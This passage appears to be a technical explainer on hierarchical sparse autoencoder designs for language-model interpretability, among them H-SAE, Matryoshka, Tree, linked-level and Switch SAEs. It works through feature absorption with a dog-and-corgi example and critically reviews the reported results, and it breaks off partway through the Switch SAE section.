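# Tree-structured, parent-gated and routed sparse autoencoders

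## What does it mean to build a hierarchy into a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out which concepts the larger model represents. At each layer, a language model holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token of text (a word or a piece of one). A single coordinate of that vector rarely corresponds to one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is meant to recover those directions by learning a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilding each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to interpret a dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that use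 it.

Standard SAEs treat the dictionary as an unordered set, although many human concepts nest: a corgi is a kind of dog, and a comma is a kind of punctuation mark. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups changed the SAE architecture so that some parts of the dictionary depend on other parts or run only for some inputs. These changes were meant to address a flaw in the flat design, which a two-concept example illustrates.

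### What the network computes

The TopK SAE is the simplest version to write down. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, give it in two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per dictionary entry, and an entry's score is the dot product of its row with the shifted input. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per entry, and the network multiplies each surviving score by its column and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Mudide and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model,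 where $x$ has 768 numbers and the baseline dictionary has 24,576 entries, with between 8 and 128 in use at a time.

A latent is one dictionary entry, with its encoder row and decoder column. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "feature" for the idealised concept in the model that a latent may or may not track. A latent fires, or is active, when its value is above zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. It equals $k$ by construction in a plain TopK SAE, but depends on the data in designs where each latent has its own threshold. A dead latent is one that has stopped firing, which *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) defines as going more than 10 million tokens without firing.

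Two measures of reconstruction quality recur in this literature. Variance explained compares the squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Loss recovered measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions. Researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and record how much worse the model's next-token prediction becomes. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts no better than with a vector of zeros. The measures can disagree, because a small error may fall on a direction that the model relies on heavily.

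### The dog and the corgi

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings about the geometry of concepts in language models. According to those findings, the vector for a specific concept is a sum. For example, the vector for "corgi" is a dog vector $d$ plus a vector $c$ for what being a corgi adds to being a dog. Suppose that $d$ and $c$ both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An input about a dog of no stated breed is $x = d$, and an input about a corgi is $x = d + c$.

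Ideally, a dictionary would have a dog latent with decoder vector $d$ and a corgi latent with decoder vector $c$, where $d$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Every corgi input would then activate both latents. A second dictionary needs only one active latent per input. It keeps the dog latent's decoder at $d$ but changes its encoder to $d - c$, and it gives the corgi latent the encoder $c$ and the decoder $d + c$. On a plain dog, with input $d$, the dog latent's score is $(d - c)\cdot d = 1$ and the corgi latent's is $c \cdot d = 0$, so the output is $d$. On a corgi, with input $d + c$, the dog latent's score is $(d - c)\cdot(d + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$ and the corgi latent's is $c\cdot(d + c) = 1$, so the output is $d + c$. The second dictionary therefore reconstructs both inputs exactly and uses one fewer latent on corgis.

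Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They let the merging run by degrees, from $\delta = 0$ (the hoped-for dictionary) to $\delta = 1$ (the merged one), with dog encoder $d - \delta c$ and corgi decoder $c + \delta d$. Reconstruction stays perfect at every $\delta$. The expected sum of the two latents' values is

$$p_{\text{corgi}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other dog}}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. If dogs of any kind appear in 25% of inputs and corgis in 5%, the frequencies that they use for parent and child in a toy experiment, the sum drops from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE whose loss includes a penalty on that sum, as many early ones did, therefore reaches a lower loss by merging. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it has a budget of $k$ latents per input, and a slot saved on the corgi is free for something else in the same text. The same authors found the effect in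 TopK SAEs that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta.

What happens to the dog latent depends on how many breeds have their own latents. When the dictionary is large enough to give every breed a merged latent, the general dog latent is no longer needed and disappears. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrow ones as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting. When only some breeds have latents, the dog latent remains but fails to fire on those breeds. For example, it fires on greyhounds but not on corgis, because the corgi latent has absorbed the dog direction. This is called feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting necessarily harmful, because the narrow latents are still easy to identify. Absorption is worse for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because a latent that looks like "dog" on inspection misses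 some dogs without any warning.

Their clearest real case comes from an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. One latent fires on tokens that begin with S and classifies them fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81), but it does not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead. Its decoder vector has only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the starts-with-S direction, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

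The same effect can appear in partial form when the nesting is not strict. In a toy run where the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone.

The proof concerns the dictionary with the lowest loss, and training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 flat SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features packed into 64 dimensions, in some runs with every feature in a nested pair. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged a pair by the study's strict criterion. A further 3,300 runs with a more usual optimiser gave the same result. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents did not closely match any true feature. The toy models that merge neatly have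 four features in 50 dimensions, so their features are not crowded. The dog and corgi example therefore explains a failure that occurs in real language models, but it does not reliably predict what a particular training run will produce.

### Coarse to fine through the loss alone

Larger dictionaries reconstruct better and cover more concepts, while the broad concepts split or develop holes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, respond to this by changing only the training loss. They keep one flat dictionary, fix an order for its latents, and require the first $m$ latents to rebuild the input by themselves, for several values of $m$ at once:

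$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m}\, z_{1:m} + b\big) \big\|^2$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the prefix lengths, the longest of which is the whole dictionary, and $b$ is the decoder's offset. The formula omits a further term meant to reduce dead latents. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, and "nested-prefix training" describes the method.

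In the example, suppose the dog latent lies inside a short prefix and the corgi latent outside it. On a corgi input, the dog latent doesn't fire in the merged dictionary, so the short prefix outputs nothing and its error is $\|d + c\|^2 = 2$. If the dog latent fires, the prefix outputs $d$ and the error is $\|c\|^2 = 1$. The full dictionary reconstructs the corgi exactly in both cases. Merging now adds one unit of error on every corgi input, which the benefit of firing one fewer latent has to outweigh. In a toy model with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that parent latents in the standard SAE stopped firing when a child was present, whereas those in the nested-prefix SAE kept firing.

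This kind of training sorts latents from coarse to fine. Early latents have to be useful when few others are available, so they tend to learn broad concepts, while later ones can specialise. But the trained network contains no links between particular latents, so nothing in it connects the corgi latent with the dog latent rather than with some other early latent. Researchers who want such pairs must search for them after training, typically by looking for latents that fire almost only when another one does. Cao and colleagues argue that these searches often return unrelated pairs.

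### Putting the links into the architecture

The alternative is to build the relation into the network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes hierarchies that a design imposes explicitly from those that emerge from constraints on training. It adds that the field has no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy. Networks described as hierarchical have rather different designs, which can be distinguished by three questions.

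In a flat SAE, with or without nested prefixes, a latent fires if its own score is high enough, either compared with other latents' scores or against a threshold. A structural design can add a condition that depends on something other than the latent's own score. Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE attaches a small child SAE to each latent of a top-level SAE, and the child runs only if that latent is active. The corgi latent sits in the dog latent's child SAE and supplies $c$, while the dog latent supplies $d$. This pair can't use the merged code above, because turning off the dog latent also turns off the corgi latent. A separate top-level latent could still learn $d + c$ whole, so whether gates reduce absorption in practice has to be tested by experiment. Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, applies a similar gate within a single dictionary that can have more than two layers. In a Switch SAE, a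 router, which is a learned classifier, sends each input to one of several expert SAEs, and the latents of all the other experts stay off.

The designer can assign each child to a parent before training, or an algorithm can revise the assignments during training. In H-SAE, each child slot permanently belongs to one parent, and training determines only which concepts fill the slots. Tree SAE periodically reassigns dead children to other parents. Reviving dead latents matters more in a gated design than in a flat one, because a child whose parent never fires cannot fire either and cannot recover by itself.

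Designs differ in whether the switch is itself a meaningful feature. In H-SAE, the dog latent gates the breed latents and also adds the dog vector to the reconstruction. Muchane and colleagues include a loss term for the top level's own reconstruction error, so that its latents are meaningful "in their own right (rather than just as routers)". The Switch router is there to save computation, and its output scales the chosen expert's contribution without adding a direction to the reconstruction. The inputs that reach an expert may appear to share a theme, but training does not require one.

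The fourth design comes from Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*. They call it HSAE, and the name "linked-level HSAE" distinguishes it from H-SAE.

| Design | What switches a latent on | Who chooses its parent | Is the switch a meaningful feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Its own score, if its parent is active | The designer, before training | Yes, the parent latent adds its own vector |
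| Switch SAE (Mudide and colleagues) | Its own score, if the router picks its expert | No parent; each latent belongs to a fixed expert | No, the router only selects and scales |
| Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues) | Its own score, if its parent is active | An algorithm that reassigns dead children during training | Yes, the parent is an ordinary latent |
| Linked-level HSAE (Luo and colleagues) | Its own score alone | A similarity rule, rerun every 5,000 training steps | No switch; the parent is a latent without control over the child |

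Linked-level HSAE is a mixed case because the tree can be read off the trained model, but a child can fire while its parent is inactive. It trains a series of SAEs of growing size and links each latent to at most one parent in the next coarser SAE, leaving the 20% with the weakest match unlinked. Parents and children are tied together only through training, which uses a loss term to pull each parent's output towards the sum of its children's outputs and randomly replaces parents with their children during reconstruction. Each level also has to reconstruct the whole activation without the others, so a corgi latent at a fine level would have to carry $d + c$, including the dog direction $d$, whereas in H-SAE it carries only $c$. Luo and colleagues accept this repetition, treating feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the model and using it to build the tree.

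The parent-before-child rule is older than SAEs. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, arranged the entries of a learned dictionary, called atoms, in a tree, and allowed a signal's code to use an atom only if it also used all of that atom's ancestors. A longer 2011 journal paper, *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, develops the method. It groups each atom with all its descendants and penalises the weighted sum of the groups' norms, $\sum_g \omega_g \|\alpha_g\|$, where $\alpha_g$ holds the coefficients in group $g$. This penalty tends to push whole groups to zero together, so that when an atom is unused, its descendants are too. The researchers fixed the tree in advance, as H-SAE does, and learning the atoms within it produced hierarchies of image patterns and of topics in text. The method had no encoder and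 solved a new optimisation problem for every signal. The rule could also fail when the coefficients had to be non-negative, as they did for text, because that constraint could set a parent to zero and leave its child in use. A hard gate like Tree SAE's prevents this by setting the child to zero whenever the parent is zero.

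## How does a parent latent switch on its own child dictionary?

In H-SAE, each top-level latent gates its own child SAE. Muchane and colleagues took this layout from a theory of how language models represent categories, which two of them, Kiho Park and Victor Veitch, had published with other colleagues a year earlier. The theory explains design choices such as the rule that each parent may use only one child at a time.

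### Categories as directions and shapes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation vector into next-token probabilities. Each token has an unembedding vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by the dot product of $v$ with the difference between their unembeddings, whatever text came before.

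What should a vector for "animal" do when someone adds it in this way? It should make animal words more likely and leave unrelated matters, such as the language of the text, as they were. It should also leave the balance between mammals and birds alone, because a vector that favoured mammals would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal". From these requirements Park and colleagues prove that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, and that every other word has a dot product of zero. The shared value gives the vector a length as well as a direction, which makes it meaningful to add and subtract concept vectors. Their main theorem concerns a specific concept and the broader one that contains it:

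$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it, just as the corgi vector in the earlier example was $d + c$. Differences between siblings, such as bird minus mammal, are also perpendicular to the animal vector. The vectors for a category's values are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape. For what the paper calls natural categories, the polytope is a simplex, so $n$ values need $n - 1$ dimensions. Four values, for example, form a tetrahedron in three dimensions.

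A category therefore has a direction for whether it applies and a subspace for which value it takes. Park and colleagues had already proposed using this structure in SAEs. A dictionary has trouble separating the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because they overlap heavily, so they suggested looking for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead.

Their evidence comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, and fitted each concept vector on 70% of the category's words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for all other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. Adding the plant-to-animal vector shifted the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and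 between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. The second shift had a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual pairs of words moved, but in no consistent direction.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objected to the orthogonality result, arguing that right angles and polytopes also appear where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Park conceded in reply that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and described the ones the team had since added. In one, they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, so that "animal" became an arbitrary set and "mammal" an arbitrary subset of it. The right angles remained because the smaller set was contained in the larger one. When they fitted parent and child on separately drawn samples of words, the cosine moved to about −0.2 in the shuffled version but stayed near 0 in the real one. This is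 decent evidence that meaning contributes something beyond set inclusion.

A further control, which replaces each parent with a random concept, is less informative than it seems, because algebra guarantees that it gives a cosine far from 0. For two vectors of equal length with cosine $\rho$, the cosine between the first vector and the difference (second minus first) is $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is −0.71 when the vectors are unrelated. The formula comes from *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which applied a version of Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. Over 120 pairs of a concept and its ancestor, this cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random pairs and the theoretical value of 0. If the vectors are about equally long, a parent and its child have a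 cosine of only about 0.1 with each other. On this evidence, the geometry does not hold for every kind of concept.

Even where the predicted geometry holds, it may have a simpler origin than the theory suggests. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar coarse-to-fine arrangement from how often words appear near one another, finds it in both word2vec (an early method for learning word vectors) and large language models, and concludes that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. The method is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, which excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Park and colleagues' technique works only at the final layer, and they call the geometry of internal layers an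 open question. Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAE on an internal layer, so although the theory is a reasonable source for the design, H-SAE's own results have to justify using it there.

### One input, step by step

H-SAE's output is a sum over the $k$ parents with the highest scores:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \Big( z_j\, d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\; \mathrm{SAE}_1^{\,j}\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\, x\big) \Big)$$

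Here $z_j$ is the score of parent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder vector, so the first term is what a flat TopK SAE would output. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the input into parent $j$'s own space, which has only 4 or 8 dimensions. A child SAE in that space keeps only its highest-scoring latent, as the subscript 1 indicates. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back to full size. Training learns both matrices without requiring them to form a true projection.

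A small example shows the order of operations. Suppose that activations have six coordinates, and that the input is a question about a corgi:

$$x = (2,\; 0.8,\; 0.6,\; 1,\; 0.03,\; 0.04)$$

The first coordinate stands for "dog" and the fourth for "question". The second and third distinguish breeds, and the last two distinguish question words. There are three parents and $k = 2$. The dog parent's score is the first coordinate, 2, and the question parent's score is the fourth, 1. The city parent's score is half of the third coordinate, 0.3. TopK drops the city parent, so the city parent's child dictionary does not run.

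For the dog parent, the down-projection gives $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its corgi child at $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 1, greyhound at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ scores −0.28, and poodle at $(0, -1)$ scores −0.6. Corgi has the highest score, so it activates and outputs $(0.8, 0.6)$. For the question parent, the down-projection gives $(0.03, 0.04)$. Its "what" child at $(0.6, 0.8)$ has the highest score, 0.05, followed by "who" at $(1, 0)$ with 0.03 and "where" at $(0, -1)$ with −0.04.

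| Parent | Parent's score | Surviving child | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | Corgi, 1 | (2, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) |
| Question | 1 | "What", 0.05 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.03, 0.04) |
| City | 0.3, below the cut | None | Nothing |

The two contributions add up to $x$ exactly. Each child SAE reads the original input, without subtracting what the parent has already explained. The gate is all or nothing. The parent's score does not multiply the child's output, so a parent that barely makes the top $k$ opens its child dictionary as fully as one that fires strongly. The child SAE always keeps its best latent, even when nothing in its dictionary fits. In that case, as with the question parent here, the closest it can get to selecting no child is a child value near zero.

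Keeping only one child active follows from the theory, in which a category takes one value at a time and each value is a corner of a polytope. The size of the child space fits the theory less well, because a simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions and Muchane and colleagues used 4 in their runs with 16 children per parent. The children of one parent therefore have to share directions to some degree, as latents do in the full activation space. The paper requires only a "low-rank subspace" that contains the polytope, and does not test larger ones.

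### What the loss rewards

Training minimises four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - \hat{x}^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The second term measures how well the parents reconstruct the input without their children, where $\hat{x}^{\text{high}}$ is the sum of the $z_j d_j$ alone. Muchane and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$ because the top level has less capacity than the whole network. In the example, the parents alone output $(2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. Their squared error is 1.0025, which adds 0.10 to the loss. If the dog parent's decoder vector shrank to zero and the corgi child supplied the whole of $(2, 0.8, 0.6)$, the full reconstruction would still be exact, but the parents' error would rise to 5.0025 and the penalty to 0.50. The term thus stops parents from only switching on their children without reconstructing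 anything themselves. Together with the full reconstruction term, it has the form of a nested-prefix loss with two prefixes, the shorter weighted a tenth as much as the longer.

The orthogonality penalty acts on the parents. With $E$ and $D$ as the top-level encoder and decoder matrices and $m$ as the number of parents, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED - \mathrm{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2 - m}$$

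The entry of $ED$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of parent $i$'s encoder row with parent $j$'s decoder vector. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the penalty is zero when each parent's encoder row is orthogonal to every other parent's decoder vector. Its coefficient is 0.1. Muchane and colleagues hoped the penalty would discourage duplicates, such as several latents for "dog". They are unsure whether it does, because they know of no good measure of the property they wanted. It did keep latents alive, with well under 1% going a million tokens without firing. This may be because a latent that never fires receives no training signal from the reconstruction terms but still appears in the penalty.

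The last term is an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute latent values at both levels, with a coefficient of 0.001. The paper describes it as applying to values outside the top $k$, but in the pseudocode it applies to the values that remain after the top-$k$ selection. The researchers added it to push weak activations towards zero, because they had noticed that very low ones were often meaningless.

None of these terms prevents feature absorption among the parents. In the earlier example with unit vectors $d$ and $c$, if the dog parent fires on a corgi and its corgi child adds $c$, the full error is 0 and the parents' error is 1, for a loss of 0.1. If a separate top-level latent has learned $d + c$ and the dog parent stays silent, both errors are 0, so the top-level term slightly favours the absorbed solution. The orthogonality penalty does not distinguish the two solutions either, because in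 the merged dictionary the dog encoder $d - c$ and the corgi decoder $d + c$ have a dot product of zero, as do the corgi encoder $c$ and the dog decoder $d$. The nested-prefix penalty on merging does not apply here, because the merged latent is in the top level, which corresponds to the short prefix.

H-SAE removes the main benefit of merging, which is freeing one of the $k$ slots. The corgi child does not count towards $k$, so a dog parent with a corgi child takes one slot, the same as a merged latent. The number of parents is also limited, so using one for each breed leaves fewer for everything else. There should be less absorption than in a flat SAE, with some remaining for specific concepts that are frequent enough to get their own parent.

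### Ablations by eye

Muchane and colleagues tested parts of the loss on a smaller problem, the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2-2B. They dropped rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032, and trained H-SAEs with 2,048 parents, 32 children per parent and $k = 5$. They ran versions without the orthogonality penalty, without the L1 penalty and without either. They compared the versions only qualitatively, by picking words such as "Queen", "Chicago" and "python" and looking at which parents and children fired and which other words activated those latents most. Neither penalty made an obvious difference to how readable the features were, and the researchers kept both for practical reasons.

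Whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, made a large difference. Park and colleagues' theory needs it because right angles correspond to unrelated meanings only after whitening. With whitened unembeddings, "Chicago" activated a parent for large cities and one for US states. With raw unembeddings, "Chicago" and "python" both activated a parent whose top words were the Italian names of four months and a markup fragment. Muchane and colleagues conclude that an objective other than Euclidean distance could "massively improve interpretability". Their main experiment still uses Euclidean distance, on layer-20 vectors scaled to length 1. The whitening method comes from the final layer, and nobody had established an equivalent for internal layers.

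The ablations don't test the parts that make H-SAE hierarchical. No run sets $\beta = 0$ to check whether parents become switches without the top-level term, and no run lets a parent keep two children.

### Results on Gemma 2-2B

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 1 billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B running on Wikipedia text. About half came from English articles and the rest from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. They trained H-SAEs for four passes over the data with $k = 32$ and either 16 or 64 children per parent. An H-SAE with about 16,000 parents and 16 children each has roughly 260,000 children. The baseline was a flat TopK SAE trained on the same vectors, which reconstructed about as well as Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the same model family.

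H-SAE reconstructed better than the baseline at every dictionary size Muchane and colleagues tried, with both 16 and 64 children, on variance explained and on the language model's loss. They call the effect dramatic, and in their main comparison the 64-child version is "on par with the standard SAE with 32 top-level features" at a quarter of the compute. The figure of 32 cannot be literal, since a flat dictionary of 32 latents with $k = 32$ would use every latent on every input. They probably mean that an H-SAE with 8,000 parents matched a flat SAE with 32,000 latents, because the size of the top level accounts for most of H-SAE's compute.

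They measured absorption with the first-letter test from SAEBench, a public set of SAE benchmarks. The test checks for cases like "short" and the starts-with-S latent. H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened, which agrees with the argument about slots above. However, the test concerns spelling, while the design's stated aim is a hierarchy of meanings.

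The cross-language test measures another kind of redundancy. Flat SAEs often learn separate latents for, say, an English and a French full stop, although the language model shares features between languages. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens into French, Spanish and German. They listed the eight most active latents on the last token of each version, then compared lists between versions by counting the latents that appeared in only one of the two. The count runs from 0 for identical lists to 16 for lists with nothing in common.

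| Language pair | H-SAE | Flat SAE | Extra latents shared by H-SAE, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.45 | 9.77 | 0.66 |
| English and Spanish | 8.19 | 9.60 | 0.70 |
| English and German | 9.37 | 10.94 | 0.78 |
| French and Spanish | 5.75 | 7.17 | 0.71 |
| French and German | 7.31 | 9.04 | 0.87 |
| Spanish and German | 7.48 | 9.27 | 0.90 |

The last column is half the difference between the other two, because each extra shared latent removes one entry from both lists. H-SAE increases the overlap for every pair, by somewhat less than one latent out of eight. English and French still share fewer than four of their eight latents under H-SAE. Muchane and colleagues do not say whether the eight latents can include children. If the lists hold only parents, part of the improvement may come from language-specific detail moving into children, which the count would leave out. That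 would still be useful to someone who wants parents that work across languages.

The paper's examples give some idea of what the two levels learn. A "marriage" parent fires on "nuptials", the Hindi word "Shaadi" and the title of a Serbian wedding show, and has children for marriage, engagement and divorce. A question-word parent has children for "what", "where" and "who", which is close to a textbook category with mutually exclusive values. Other families fit the theory less well. An "airports" parent has children that include one for US airports, one for the literal token "airport" and one for airport size. A large American airport fits more than one of these, but H-SAE can activate only one. A "Bay Area" parent has a child for Stanford, which is in the Bay Area but is not a kind of Bay Area. These groupings may well help a person reading the dictionary, but they are more often topical families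 than the nested sets that Park and colleagues define.

### More active latents than the baseline

Both networks in the reconstruction comparison have $k = 32$, but this gives the flat SAE 32 active latents and H-SAE up to 64, because each of H-SAE's 32 active parents can also activate one child. A flat SAE also reconstructs better with more active latents, and a baseline with $k = 64$ would show how much of H-SAE's gain comes from that alone. Muchane and colleagues do not report one. Their compute comparison can't replace this baseline, because raising $k$ in a flat TopK SAE takes very little extra computation.

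Counting each child as a full latent would probably overcorrect. Choosing one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, whereas choosing one of 16 children takes 4 once the parent is known. A child can also change the reconstruction only within its parent's small subspace. The fair baseline for H-SAE lies somewhere between $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, and results at both ends would have bracketed the true gain.

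The same confound affects the absorption result. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, so H-SAE might absorb less simply because it activates up to twice as many latents. Its dictionary size also gives it an advantage, since at an equal number of parents it has 17 or 65 times as many latents in total as the baseline.

The less often H-SAE's children are active, the more the count of 64 overstates its real activity. The word-level examples suggest that many children contribute very little. For "Queen", the five active parents represent kings, women, the letters "Qu", job titles such as "Officer", and chairmen. The king parent has a value of 0.53, but all five surviving children have magnitudes below 0.001. For "Chicago", one child of five is clearly active, a child for Midwestern states under the parent for US states. For "python", two are clearly active, which brings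 the total to three of fifteen children across the three words.

Muchane and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since a child should stay inactive when its parent's finer distinctions do not matter. That explanation is fair for "Queen" under the job-title parent, but less convincing under the king parent, where the surviving child responds to crowns and royalty. One of the active children for "python" responds to "Python" and "py", but its parent's top words are "pit", "Pit" and "pits", so the link between them seems to be spelling rather than meaning.

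These examples come from the unembedding runs, which used a smaller $k$ than the main experiment and an L1 coefficient 2.5 times as high. The researchers say they saw similar behaviour at layer 20, but they chose to show only cases with strongly active children. They don't report the average number of children with activations above some small threshold, which would show whether the layer-20 network behaves more like one with 40 active latents or one with 60.

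Muchane and colleagues describe nested-prefix training as the closest related work but compare H-SAE only against a flat TopK SAE, so their results do not show whether the architecture achieves more than a change of loss would. The later Tree SAE experiments do not show this either, because they leave out H-SAE. Cao and colleagues compare their design with nested-prefix, TopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs (the last of which picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over).

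### The same gate in an image model

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reuses H-SAE's gate in concept-based models, which predict human-readable concepts from an image and then use those concepts to predict the final answer. A user can inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one. Such models normally need a label for every concept. Hill and colleagues want to start from coarse labels only, such as "contains fruit", and discover "apple" and "red apple" without further labelling.

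The HiSAE network takes as input the vector that an already trained model has learned for one labelled concept. It has 4,096 parents, of which 32 stay active, and each parent has its own dictionary of 512 children. As in H-SAE, a child contributes only when its parent is active. The rest of the design is simpler than H-SAE's, because the child encoders take the input directly instead of a projection of it, and the loss is plain squared error with no separate term for the parents. Each active parent keeps 16 children, while in H-SAE it keeps one.

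Hill and colleagues tested two levels of discovery on a synthetic dataset of kitchen scenes, which they adapted so that apples, potatoes and peppers came in several varieties. They matched each known but withheld concept to the discovered one that predicted it best, and measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ingredients averaged 0.80 and varieties 0.79, and most of the varieties were matched in every run. These averages somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because a match counted only if it scored above 0.7. On four other image datasets, which have no labels for a second level, the discovered concepts were about as accurate as those from an earlier pipeline with a flat SAE. They were slightly better on one dataset, level on another, and up to three points worse on the other two. Correcting the discovered concepts by hand often improved the model's final answers,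 but for some concepts it had no effect or made them worse, most noticeably on the kitchen scenes. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors in the discovered labels are the cause.

HiSAE's sparsity is hard to compare with H-SAE's. Each concept vector has only 16 numbers, but up to 544 latents (32 parents and 512 children) can be active on it. With so many available, good reconstruction is almost no evidence that the latents are real concepts, so the evidence has to come from how well they match withheld labels. The loss also has no top-level term, so nothing in it requires a parent to be informative without its children.

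Hill and colleagues note that one could extend the design recursively by attaching another dictionary to every child, but they tested two levels to keep evaluation simple. Size would soon become an obstacle, because HiSAE already has about 2 million children. A third level with 512 latents for each child would have more than a billion latents, while the dataset has 10,000 training images.

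## How do Switch sparse autoencoders route inputs to expert dictionaries?

Mudide and colleagues designed the Switch SAE to reduce the compute needed for very wide dictionaries. A flat TopK SAE must score every latent before keeping the top $k$. With 24,576 latents and $k = 32$, the encoder computes 24,576 dot products for each input, but the decoder uses only 32 of the results. A Switch SAE avoids most of this work because its router first picks one expert SAE, and the encoder then scores only that expert's latents.

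Switch sparse autoencoders take their routing from mixture-of-experts language models, which split a layer's parameters into separate networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. Early versions ran at least two experts per token because their designers conjectured that a router could not learn without comparing experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer found in *Switch Transformers* (2021) that one expert was enough. Mudide and colleagues (ICLR 2025) adopted the single-expert rule and the loss term that goes with it.

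### From router scores to a reconstruction

The router multiplies the shifted input by a matrix with one row per expert and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

The input goes to expert $i^*$, the one with the highest probability. Each expert is a small TopK SAE without an offset of its own:

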